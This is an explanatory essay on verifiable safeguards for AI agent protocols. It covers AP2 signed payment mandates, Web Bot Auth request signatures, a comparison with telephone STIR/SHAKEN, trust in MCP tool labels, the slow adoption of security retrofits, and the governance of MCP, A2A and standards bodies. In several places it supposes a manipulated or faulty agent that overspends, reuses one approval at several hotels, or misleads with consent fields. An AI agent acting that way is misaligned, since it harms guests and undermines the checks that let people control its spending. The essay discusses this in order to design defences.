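A gatekeeper can enforce a rule only if it can tell when somebody has broken it. Most proposals for giving hotels and websites that ability rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the message with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. The check fails if even one character has changed, but passing it doesn't show that the message is true.

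### Consent: a signed approval for a $372 room

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to secure purchases that agents make. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as "a potential attacker", since a language model can make mistakes or be manipulated. All checks therefore have to run in ordinary, predictable code.

The guest's authority travels in two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate goes to the hotel and covers what the agent is buying. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details, such as a digital wallet. An "open" mandate states the guest's conditions before anyone has chosen a room, and a "closed" mandate authorises one finished booking. (An introduction to AP2 from PayPal uses the older names Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate.)

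Suppose the guest will be on a plane when TripHelper makes the booking:

1. TripHelper drafts the guest's conditions, which are a refundable room on Friday for at most $400. It passes them to a Trusted Surface, a screen that AP2 requires to run on ordinary code and not on an AI model.
2. The Trusted Surface shows the guest the conditions. Once the guest approves, TripHelper receives signed open mandates. They contain TripHelper's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
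3. The hotel sends TripHelper a signed offer of a room at $372.
4. TripHelper writes closed mandates for this offer and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the offer, a short number derived from the offer's contents.
5. The credential provider compares the open and closed Payment Mandates. If they agree, it releases a payment credential.
6. TripHelper sends the hotel this credential and the Checkout Mandates. The hotel makes its own checks, and its payment processor takes the money.

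Simplified, with the field names in plain words, the credential provider sees this:

```
OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE          signed for the guest
  agent's key:  TripHelper-key
  expires:      Friday 18:00
  condition:    total at most $400

CLOSED PAYMENT MANDATE        signed with TripHelper-key
  offer:        hash of the hotel's signed offer
  total:        $372
```

If the total were $450, the credential provider would have to return an error and withhold the payment credential. It would also have to withhold the credential if TripHelper sent no mandate. This is much better than a plain approval field, because a company holding the money the hotel wants releases it only after a check it can perform itself.

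The hotel can verify the signatures and the expiry time on its own documents. It can also check that the hash matches the offer it made, so TripHelper can't use an approval for the double room to book a suite. AP2 requires a random element in the hotel's signature on the offer, because without it a credential provider could hash every likely combination of room and price and work out what the guest had bought.

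Who checks the $400 limit depends on which mandate contains it. If it is in the Payment Mandate, the credential provider checks it, and the hotel need never learn the number, because agents must show each party only the conditions that party has to evaluate. If it is in the Checkout Mandate, the hotel has to see the limit to apply it. The hotel has already signed an offer at $372 by then, but it could still reject the mandate and offer a more expensive room, or remember the guest's budget for future bookings.

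Some of AP2's rules are harder to check. For example, an agent mustn't present the same open mandate again until it has received a rejection, because otherwise one approval could pay for rooms at several hotels. A second hotel can't tell that the agent has already presented the mandate to the first. The credential provider is better able to notice, if both payments go through it. The current version doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, so AP2 doesn't yet close the gap in delegation that Darapaneni and colleagues found in MCP and A2A.

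If the guest is present, the Trusted Surface shows the finished $372 offer instead of a set of conditions. According to AP2, an ordinary web checkout can often do the same job, so the protocol adds most when the guest is absent.

### What the guest saw and understood

A valid mandate proves less about the guest than it seems to. AP2 lets the hotel accept a signature made with the guest's own credential or a signature from an agent provider on a trusted list. In the second case, the hotel has to trust a company such as TripHelper's maker. AP2 also lets one company fill several or all of its roles, so the same firm may run both the agent and the approval screen. The firm has promised that this screen runs on ordinary code and shows the guest the real conditions, but the hotel can't see the screen.

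AP2 describes the mandates and receipts as evidence, in a dispute, of what the user and the other parties saw. They are good evidence of what somebody signed, but a card company would still have to trust whoever controlled the screen about what the user saw. AP2 leaves the handling of disputes to others.

Users may not read a consent screen, even an honest one. The best measurements come from older kinds of prompt. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Android then listed an app's permissions just before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

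People don't ignore every prompt, though. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty website certificates but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers have different users, so the design of the warnings may not explain the whole difference. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings.

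Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93% of permission prompts. We can't infer from this how many prompts they read, because even careful readers would approve most requests from an agent that mostly asks to do sensible things. But someone who has approved thirteen requests in a row has little reason to study the fourteenth.

This evidence favours open mandates over a prompt at every hotel. But a guest who skims an open mandate has approved everything it permits, including rooms they would have turned down.

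No change to the message format would let the hotel know whether the guest had skimmed the page. A Trusted Surface could record that the guest spent nine seconds on the page or ticked a box beside the price, but that record would be another statement from the company that runs the screen.

### Disclosure: signed requests from automated visitors

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an automated visitor can sign its requests so that a website recognises it. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group adopted their draft on 1 September 2026 (IETF, 2026, document history).

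TripHelper's maker would publish its public keys at a fixed address on its own website. A request from TripHelper would then look roughly like this:

```
GET /rooms?night=friday
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://triphelper.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796428800; expires=1796432400;
                 keyid="ba3e64=="; tag="web-bot-auth"
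Signature: sig=abc==
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the location of the keys. The hotel fetches them and uses the one that matches `keyid` to verify the signature. The entry `@authority` stands for the hotel's own web address, so a signature made for this hotel fails at any other. The two long numbers are the times when the signature was made and when it expires, here an hour apart. The draft recommends a gap of no more than 24 hours.

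If the check succeeds, the hotel knows that the request came from somebody who holds a key published at `triphelper.example`. The hotel can then recognise TripHelper on its next visit, raise its request limit, or block it. An impostor can no longer use its name, as some crawlers have done with `robots.txt`. The hotel still doesn't know whether the agent is well behaved or whether the guest authorised the request. A badly behaved operator can also switch to a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the method for honest programs that want websites to recognise them.

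A signature of this kind is a poor substitute for the guest's approval. In its shortest permitted form, as above, it doesn't cover the page TripHelper requests or the contents of a booking. Until it expired, someone who intercepted it could attach it to a different request to the same hotel. To prevent this, agents should cover more of the request, and a hotel can require a number that changes every time. The keys also mustn't belong to a particular person, so the method identifies a company or service without naming the guest.

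Visitors that don't sign pose the greater difficulty. Signing is voluntary, and most web requests have no signature. According to the draft, "Absence of a signal is not evidence", so a site can't conclude from an unsigned request that the sender is a program, is a person, or has something to hide.

Disclosure is much easier to require in a channel meant for software. A hotel can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, but doing this on its public website would turn away nearly all its human customers, because their browsers don't sign requests. Every caller on its MCP server is a program, so the hotel could require signatures there without locking people out.

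During the review of the group's charter in October 2025, Paul Wouters questioned a plan for websites to request further information from bots. He asked why the server should have to process material from a possibly malicious bot, instead of the bot having to find out what the site demands (IETF, *Web Bot Auth*, 2025). He still voted for the charter. Under the adopted method, the server does some of this work, since it has to fetch keys from an address the bot supplies.

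### The same idea on the telephone

Telephone companies in the United States have been signing calls for about five years, so their experience gives some idea of what signatures can achieve. Their system, STIR/SHAKEN, is meant to stop callers from faking the number shown on the recipient's screen. An IETF working group wrote the underlying protocols, and two industry bodies specified how telephone companies should use them.

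Unlike Web Bot Auth, it is compulsory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a 2019 law led regulators to require it from large telephone companies by 30 June 2021 and from smaller ones over the next two years. The caller's telephone company signs each call and assigns it one of three levels, known as attestations:

- An A means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.
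- A B means that it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the right to the number.
- A C means that it can vouch for neither, as with many calls that arrive from abroad.

The recipient's telephone company verifies the signature. It can then use the level to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

Coverage is still incomplete. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of the calls its customers received that month arrived signed, the highest share it has recorded. Only 33.8% had an A, the highest level. TransNexus sells software for signing and screening calls, and it sees only the traffic that reaches its customers. The Congressional Research Service puts the share of all traffic with the highest level at about 45%. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls with internet technology, and many smaller companies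 still use older equipment.

The number of robocalls, which are automated or prerecorded calls, hasn't fallen much:

| Measure | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| All US robocalls, five years to 2025 | About 50 to 55 billion a year | Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* |
| All US robocalls, 2025 | 52.5 billion, down about 1% on 2024 | Telecompetitor |
| All US robocalls, 12 months to July 2026 | 48.7 billion, the lowest 12-month total since September 2022 | ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) |
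| Spam robocalls only, 2025 | 2.56 billion a month, up from 2.14 billion and the most since 2019 | The Independent |

The first three rows include calls that people want, such as medical appointment reminders, so the total may have stayed level while the unwanted share grew. The figures also do not prove that the signatures failed, because nobody knows how many robocalls there would have been without them. The Congressional Research Service credits STIR/SHAKEN with a fall of about 11% in illegal, high-volume calls from faked numbers between 2021 and 2022, but finds that the effect of STIR/SHAKEN on the total is hard to pinpoint.

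The signatures do give some information about which calls are likely to be robocalls. In TransNexus' August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of the calls with an A and 7.8% of those with a C, so it is reasonable for a telephone company to treat C calls with more suspicion.

But TransNexus also looked at the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed, and found that 71% of the calls these companies signed had an A. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, quotes an earlier TransNexus figure of 89.4% for the ten most prolific sources. A scammer who rents a number under a registered company name may be entitled to an A, because the level depends on the right to use the number, not the purpose of the call. Some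 telephone companies also give an A without checking, and one firm told the FCC that these companies earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". TNS, which analyses calls for telephone companies, reports that an A now gives less assurance that a call is legitimate.

TripHelper's maker would be in a similar position if it certified its own agents' good conduct. It earns more when they make more bookings, and a hotel that received the certificate couldn't tell whether the maker had vetted the agents carefully or not at all.

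Signatures have been more useful for tracing bad calls to their source. Investigators can use the signed records to follow a campaign back through one telephone company after another. The FCC can then strike the responsible company off a national register, and the others must refuse its calls. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) reports that the FCC shut down 1,400 violators that year. Even so, one analysis submitted to the FCC attributed 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers. Investigators had evidently identified many of the sources, but other companies were still connecting their calls.

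In May 2026 the FCC proposed banning telephone companies from accepting unsigned calls on internet-based networks. The law had required signing for almost five years, but unsigned calls could still get through. Senders of unwanted messages can also switch to a channel that has no signatures. STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover texts, and automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to figures quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Texting may have grown for other reasons as well, but an agent blocked by a hotel's MCP server can similarly switch to the hotel's website, which is just as convenient.

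The comparison is somewhat unfair to Web Bot Auth, because a hotel may turn away any program, while a telephone company has to connect calls from strangers. Operators of well-known agents also want hotels to recognise them and let them in, which gives them a reason to sign that robocallers lack. Still, experience with telephone calls gives little reason to expect that dishonest operators will stand out by not signing, at least while so much ordinary traffic is also unsigned.

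### Safety: what a server claims about its own tools

The most common safety claim comes from the server an agent connects to. For example, a hotel's MCP server might label its search tool as read-only. Under MCP, clients are already supposed to distrust labels from unfamiliar servers.

The host is right to distrust the hotel's claims about its tool, because the tool's code runs on the hotel's computer. The host receives only a list of rooms, which could look the same if the search also placed a hold on a room or passed the guest's dates to an advertising company. If the hotel signed its list of tools, the host could verify who made the claims but not whether they were true. RFC 3514, Steve Bellovin's April Fools' joke of 2003, illustrates the problem with an "evil bit" that attackers must set on their own traffic so that firewalls can discard it.

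A tool's label can be accurate when the host approves the tool and become false later if the server changes what the tool does without updating the label.

To measure how often labels are accurate, someone would have to run each tool and watch what happens inside the server, which outsiders usually can't do. The descriptions that servers provide to the model are easier to study. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan et al., 2026) examined 856 tools from 103 servers and found at least one flaw in 97.1% of the descriptions, while 56% didn't state clearly what the tool was for. The study assessed how well the descriptions were written, not whether they were true. Still, it suggests that a host would get unreliable information about many tools even if every developer were honest.

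It is much easier to check whether a server requires a login, since anyone can send a request without one and see what comes back. Researchers therefore have good numbers on this. Zhou and colleagues, for example, found that about two in five live remote servers let anyone use their tools. Astrix, a security company that sells products for securing credentials, instead examined the code of more than 5,200 open-source servers for *State of MCP Server Security 2025*. It found that 88% needed some kind of credential, but 53% relied on fixed secrets such as access keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. The two results don't conflict, because Astrix also counted credentials that a server uses to reach another company's service, and these may not keep strangers out of the server itself.

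A login shows only that the server controls who can use it. A server with strict access controls can still have a tool that deletes the wrong files.

A host doesn't have to rely on a tool's label when someone other than the tool's author controls what the tool can reach. If a server runs on the guest's laptop, the host can start it without permission to change any files, and the operating system will block every attempt to write, regardless of the label. A remote server that works on the guest's email needs a token from the email provider. If the token is read-only, the provider will refuse a request to delete a message. Neither method helps with the hotel's own search tool, because the hotel owns both the tool and the data behind it.

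Limits that a third party enforces are also the best protection against a model that has gone wrong. A manipulated agent would pass every identity check, because its messages are valid, its signature from TripHelper is genuine and its login works. It can also claim an innocent purpose. But if the guest's Payment Mandate allows at most $400, the credential provider will turn down a $900 suite, regardless of why the agent chose it. The agent could still book a bad room for $399, because the check only limits how much the guest can lose and leaves the quality of the choice to the host.

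The same kind of safeguard can therefore be easy or impossible to check, depending on who controls the data, the money or the screen. The table sorts the examples accordingly.

| Safeguard | Who asserts it | Who can check it | If it is missing or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | | | |
| The booking matches the hotel's offer | Agent, in a closed mandate | Hotel, by comparing hashes | Hotel refuses the booking |
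| The price is within the guest's limit | Guest, in an open mandate | Whoever receives the limit, preferably the credential provider | No payment credential, or the hotel refuses |
| The approval hasn't expired | Guest, in an open mandate | Hotel and credential provider | They reject the mandate |
| The request comes from the holder of a published key | Agent's operator | Any website | Site treats the sender as unidentified |
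| The server requires a login | Server | Any client, by trying without one | Client can refuse to connect |
| A local tool can't change files | Host, which sets the permissions | The user's operating system | System blocks the change |
| **Partly checkable** | | | |
| The guest approved the purchase | Guest's device or the agent's provider | Hotel can verify the signature but not who was at the screen | A missing signature stops the purchase; a false approval may surface in a dispute |
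| The caller is an AI agent | Agent's operator | Sites can recognise operators that sign | Silence reveals nothing |
| The agent's operator is reputable | A company that vouches for it | Sites can verify who vouched, but not how carefully | Bad operators can carry good certificates |
| An open mandate isn't in use at two hotels | Agent | Credential provider, if it handles both payments | The guest may pay for two rooms |
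| **Not checkable from the messages** | | | |
| The guest read and understood the conditions | Whoever runs the screen | Nobody in the exchange | The booking goes through |
| A remote tool does only what its label states | Server | Only somebody who can inspect the server | The call succeeds as usual |
| The hotel uses the guest's data only for the booking | Hotel | An auditor or a regulator | The guest may never find out |

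## Whether safeguards can be added later

MCP doesn't require signed approvals or signed identities, and its maintainers could reasonably wait to require them until people know more about how agents behave. Bucknall and colleagues make the fullest case against waiting, arguing that agent protocols that neglect security early will accumulate problems that get harder to fix as more people adopt them. If they are right, later maintainers may be unable to add these safeguards.

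### Practical and economic obstacles

Bucknall and colleagues describe practical and economic obstacles to adding security late. Practical obstacles make the work itself hard. For example, encryption slows messages a little, upgrades can interrupt a service, and old versions usually have to keep working, which lets attackers exploit them. Economic obstacles give a company little reason to do the work even when it can, often because the safeguard is nearly useless until others adopt it. People may also compare a secure product's price with that of the insecure one they already have, and refuse to pay more.

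A hotel that had to rewrite its server to verify signed approvals would face a practical obstacle. If the rewrite were easy but hardly any host sent signed approvals, the obstacle would be economic.

The early internet connected a small group of researchers who mostly trusted each other. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. The university's commission on the incident still thought that scholars shouldn't have to build "walls as high as the sky". Engineers later designed secure replacements for several of the internet's protocols, but these spread slowly.

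### Three secure replacements

The IETF published the standard for encrypted web pages, HTTPS, in 2000. Payment card rules required it for purchases, but most other sites did not use it. Certificates cost money and were hard to install, and a site lost little by staying unencrypted. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015. By about 2020, the share had reached 95–99%.

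Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with spreading HTTPS. A service called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. Let's Encrypt mainly removed a practical obstacle, and the warnings mainly removed an economic one, since an unencrypted site now risked putting off visitors. The federal order covered few websites, so it probably had less direct effect.

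The last few per cent then barely moved for five years. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and found that many of them just hadn't paid attention to the switch, though it wasn't especially hard. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. Until then it had shown a "Not Secure" label. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people could overlook this label and that it appeared only after their data was exposed.

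Chrome could ask users before opening sites without HTTPS because few such sites were left. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. In 2015, the same rule could have interrupted more than half of all page visits.

DNSSEC, published in 2005, has done much worse. It adds signatures to the directory that turns a domain name into a numerical address, so that an attacker can't substitute a false one. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) gives two adoption rates for 2025, 36% and 7%. The 36%, as CircleID explains, is the share of users' lookups that go through a computer that checks signatures, and the 7% is the share of domains that have them. A lookup is protected only if the computer checks signatures and the domain has them. If people used all domains equally and the two rates were unrelated, about 2.5% of lookups would be protected.

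Domain owners who wanted DNSSEC had to complete several manual steps, and a mistake could take their domain offline. Some national registries, including those for Switzerland and Sweden, now automate the work. The registry for `.com`, which holds 42% of the world's domains, can't do so until it gets approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names.

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) is how networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. A false announcement, accidental or malicious, can send traffic to the wrong place. Since 2012, address holders have been able to publish signed statements of which network may announce their addresses. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that such statements covered 60.3% of routes by March 2026, about six percentage points more than a year earlier. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) notes that the statements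 offer little protection unless other networks check them.

China was the main exception to this slow progress. According to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, the country's coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026 because the national registry published statements for its large internet providers, and one signed file grew from 69 entries to 19,975.

Bucknall and colleagues chose cases of slow adoption, but TLS 1.3 spread quickly because a few browser makers and large websites controlled much of the traffic. Retrofits therefore seem to be slow mainly when thousands of organisations have to act separately. If one organisation can act for the rest, it may finish in months.

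The internet's history also shows the risk of specifying too much at the start. In the 1980s, European governments and large computer makers backed a rival to the internet's protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Its committees tried to specify everything before anyone had built it, and the result was so complex that companies struggled to make compatible products. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were coordinating their work by email over the internet's protocols. OSI's problem was complexity in general, not security rules, but it shows that a protocol can lose its users before its safeguards have any effect.

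### An adoption trap in numbers

Suppose 100 firms make hosts. Adopting a safeguard costs a firm 2. Each adopter gets 5 back, but only if at least 60 firms adopt it.

| Firms with the safeguard | Result for each adopter | Result for each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 59 | −2 | 0 |
| 60 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 − 2 = 3 | (none left) |

All 100 firms would be better off if they all adopted the safeguard, but the first to adopt it loses 2. If a firm thinks there is a probability *p* that at least 59 others will adopt, it can expect to gain 5*p* − 2 by adopting, which is positive only if *p* is above 40%. A firm that sees no others adopting has no reason to be that confident, and its own inaction discourages the others.

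A default can change whether firms use a safeguard. Suppose MCP's official software kits turn the safeguard on by default, and 70 firms leave it on. Each of those firms gains 3, and each of the remaining 30 would gain 3 by turning it on too. But if only 50 firms leave it on, each of them loses 2 and has a reason to turn it off.

A mandate works if the fine for not adopting the safeguard is more than 2, because adopting is then cheaper whatever other firms do. The mandate doesn't have to cover every firm, because once 60 comply, the other 40 have a reason to adopt the safeguard even without a fine.

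Free tools help less directly. If they cut the cost of adopting from 2 to 0.5, a firm that adopts alone still loses money, but it needs only 10% confidence that the others will adopt too, instead of 40%.

The example describes DNSSEC and route signing better than HTTPS, which protects a site's visitors even if no other site uses it. For agents, Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as free scanning of MCP servers, software kits that warn about uncertified servers, and large buyers that insist on certification. A host such as Anthropic could also make a safeguard a condition of listing in Claude's directory, which has more than 950 servers according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). But as Bucknall and colleagues point out, such measures can spread a safeguard only after somebody has defined it in the specification.

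### What MCP's revisions cost

MCP's own history is the best evidence that agent protocols are still cheap to change. It has had five versions in 20 months, and its treatment of logins has changed several times:

- **November 2024:** Anthropic launched MCP without an authorization framework.
- **March 2025:** The maintainers added an optional login. A client that a server had never met could register itself automatically.
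- **November 2025:** They moved to a different method, in which the client publishes a description of itself at a web address, because many developers had implemented automatic registration badly. The old method stayed as a fallback.
- **July 2026:** They removed the handshake and sessions, and formally deprecated automatic registration.

The July changes broke existing software. The Agentic AI Foundation expected modest updates for most servers that only look things up and a broader redesign for those that relied on sessions. Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledged that migrating would take some work, but the protocol's four main software kits supported the new version on the day of release.

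A2A's version 1.0 also broke existing software, and its development kits took longer to support the new version. The JavaScript kit was ready four months after the specification. Ghumare advises developers to plan around that gap, because the project's six kits aren't released at the same time.

MCP's maintainers came close to replacing its basic message format in one release, which nobody could have done for the web. This is a serious problem for the claim by Bucknall and colleagues that the internet's difficulties are a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown that MCP has a security deficit now.

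However, developers had asked for the July changes. Removing sessions made servers easier to run, so the developers who did the migration work also benefited from it. A rule requiring hosts to collect a signed approval would give many developers extra work that benefits someone else.

Changing a specification also doesn't change the servers already running. MCP's specification had included a login for roughly a year when Zhou and colleagues found that two in five live remote servers were open to anyone. Automatic registration is deprecated but still works, and because MCP keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, servers can probably keep using it until July 2027 or later.

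### How fast the number of servers is growing

Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has counted the MCP servers and tools that a safeguard added later would have to reach. For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, an MCP server registry, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein removed duplicates and projects that no user had starred, used a language model to check that each remaining entry was a real server, and kept only those with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools in February 2026.

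Bucknall and colleagues cite the unfiltered count of more than 70,000 servers when they compare MCP's growth with the internet's. The verified count is about a quarter of that, but it excludes private servers, and there may be many of them.

Even so, the number of public tools rose from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 thirteen months later, doubling about every two and a half months. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Downloads are a rough measure of use because they count installations and miss servers that run remotely. Stein could also match only 3,854 servers to download records.

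At that pace, a safeguard that arrives two and a half months late has twice as many tools to reach. But fewer than 3% of the tools that existed in February 2026 had been there in January 2025, so the login rules of March 2025 came before nearly all of them. As long as growth continues, a new default in the software kits will reach most future tools when developers first write them. This becomes less reliable once growth slows.

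Use is also concentrated. Companies such as PayPal and GitHub publish official servers that contain under 5% of the tools but account for 58% of the downloads. Persuading those companies to add safeguards would therefore cover a large share of use, much as one registry did for China's routes.

AI may also lower the practical obstacles. In February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs that a coding agent had helped to write them, up from 6% in January 2025. An agent that can write a server can probably update one, but the owner would still need a reason to ask for the update.

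### When the right answer is in dispute

Bucknall and colleagues limit their argument to security, where people mostly agree on goals such as keeping strangers from reading a customer's card number. But people disagree about whether a standing limit of $400 counts as consent to a particular room, and whether a hotel is entitled to know that an agent is calling.

The economic obstacles still apply to consent and disclosure, and they may be worse for disclosure. In the example above, the safeguard lasts without a mandate once 60 firms have it. Disclosure might not, because a host that stopped disclosing could still win customers from those that continued. The mandate would then have to be permanent, however many firms disclosed.

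The case for waiting is stronger for consent rules, because early designers may not know what agents will be used to do. Tools that take actions, such as editing files or sending emails, made up 27% of use in Stein's data when MCP launched and 65% by February 2026. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 in about a year. A consent rule written in 2024 would mostly have concerned agents that read information.

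Suppose that rule had required a field reading `approved: true`, meaning that a person had clicked a button. Hotels would have written software that relied on it. Hosts that later wanted to use standing limits would have had to either write `true` misleadingly or persuade every hotel to accept a new value. The adoption trap would then keep the bad field in place, since a better one would again cost each firm 2 and return nothing until 60 had switched. This can happen even in security. MCP's maintainers replaced a method of automatic registration within eight months and still have to support it.

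Mistakes in consent rules are also harder to notice. When North Korea made an error in signing its routes, the country's small internet went down, so somebody had to correct it. If a hotel misreads an approval, it still gets the booking and may not notice the mistake.

Designers can make omissions and mistakes easier to fix by planning for replacement. Website certificates identify the type of key they use, so a browser can reject one type without redesigning the whole system. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificates that depend on one common type of key, starting on 15 March 2027. Site owners have about three and a half months to replace them, or their visitors will see a full-page warning. If an approval field identified the definition of consent it used, hotels could similarly stop accepting an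 old definition on a set date, provided that enough hosts had adopted the new one by then.

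## Who may choose the values, and what law adds

Somebody would have to write each definition of consent that an approval field could name, and decide when to retire old ones. The definitions would determine, for example, whether a standing limit of $400 counts as approval of a particular room. How much say guests and hotels would have depends on which organisation writes them.

### Two lead maintainers and eight companies

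MCP has two lead maintainers, who hold "ultimate authority" over its direction and keep their posts for life. Six core maintainers rank below them and have the final say on technical matters, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who give the fullest account of this structure. Anyone can contribute and earn more responsibility through good work, but the top two ranks are open only by invitation. Only the lead maintainers may propose changes to these rules.

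Someone who wanted a mandatory approval field could therefore write a proposal and argue for it in public. If the core maintainers turned it down, the only people left to persuade would be the two lead maintainers, whom the community cannot remove. PyTorch, a widely used AI software project, also has a leader without a fixed term, but a large majority of its core maintainers can vote that leader out.

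Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, but this hierarchy stayed in place. The foundation has a governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects, and a technical committee, which oversees good practice. Eight "platinum" members, the most the charter allows, each appoint one person to the board and one to the committee. They are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

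The Agentic AI Foundation's "gold" members together get one seat on the board and none on the committee. Members in the lower tiers, including the universities and non-profits that have joined, have no seat on either. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new gold members in February, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase. Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo followed in August, when the foundation had 247 members in total (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). Those 21 gold members alone would have seven board seats under the PyTorch Foundation's rules and three under those of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a sister body for cloud software.

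For the Agentic AI Foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to its charter, because each contributed a founding project. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation before the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, so it is unclear whether Google has the same veto.

The Agentic AI Foundation argues that direct competitors will share a standard only if no single participant controls it. That is a reasonable argument for a foundation, and eight rivals probably keep each other in check. But they also share interests that a hotel guest doesn't have. The board also doesn't decide what MCP requires.

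Bucknall and colleagues warn that the lead maintainers could favour their employers' products, block a feature that helps a competitor, or leave out a security measure that an employer dislikes, but they don't claim that anyone has abused this power. Defenders of the arrangement can argue that a small group keeps a fast-growing protocol coherent. Given how quickly MCP has changed, this is a stronger defence than saying that unhappy developers are free to copy MCP and start a rival version, since most companies that could back a rival already support MCP. Bucknall and colleagues also accept that concentrated power might help security, because leaders could impose it from the top. The lead maintainers could add an approval field within months, though they could also block one.

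### Three votes in A2A

A2A's rules give more people a vote, but every voter represents a company. A March 2026 version of the project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* puts a steering committee in charge. Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM each hold one seat and choose their own representative. The public can attend meetings and watch recordings.

The committee aims for consensus. If it has to vote, half the members must attend and a majority of those present wins, so three companies could decide if only four attend. The A2A project uses the same rule to make an extension official, after its supporters have shown some evidence of adoption or interest. Three companies could therefore approve or reject a standard way to carry a guest's consent between agents.

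These rules were written for a startup phase, before A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August. The committee was supposed to choose its permanent make-up, possibly by election, 18 months after the project began, which falls in late 2026.

### Appeals at the IETF and the W3C

The IETF has no members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list and object to a draft. The chairs judge whether the group has reached rough consensus, sometimes by asking attendees to hum. A participant who thinks the chairs got it wrong can appeal to the area director who supervises the group, then to the IESG, and then to the IAB.

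Participants can also replace the leaders. A committee of ten randomly drawn contributors chooses people for most of the senior posts, usually for two-year terms. One way to qualify for the draw is to have attended three of the last five meetings. Twenty eligible participants can petition to recall a leader, and a second randomly drawn committee can then remove the leader by a three-quarters vote.

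People dispute how open this is in practice. Bucknall and colleagues note that technology companies pay staff to take part full-time "as individuals". They also cite an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of drafts between 2010 and 2019. Critics also describe a confrontational culture that keeps non-profits out. The random draw doesn't solve this, because the pool is mostly people who can spare the time for several meetings a year.

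When someone loses a dispute at the IETF, anyone can still read the objection, and participants can remove the area director who opposed it. The dispute over DAWN, the group on finding agents, is an example. The minutes of a July meeting (IETF, 2026) record Usama Sardar arguing that the group's scope should include trust, since some of the agents that people found might be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the area director, insisted on a narrow scope, and the approved charter leaves trust evaluation out.

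Organisations pay to join the W3C, but anyone can file a formal objection, and a council made up mostly of elected members has to answer it. If enough member organisations support an appeal, it goes to a vote of all members, as happened over copy-protected video.

The W3C's *Call for Participation in AI Agent Protocol Community Group* (2025) set up a group to develop open protocols that let AI agents find, identify and work with each other. The group is free to join, but its reports are not W3C standards, so formal objections and votes would come later, if at all.

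| Body | Who decides | Who can take part | What someone who loses can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Two lead maintainers, above six core maintainers | Anyone can contribute; the leaders are invited | Appeal to the lead maintainers, or start a rival |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Eight platinum companies, plus one board seat for gold members | Paying members and associates | Little; three companies can veto changes to the charter until late 2028 |
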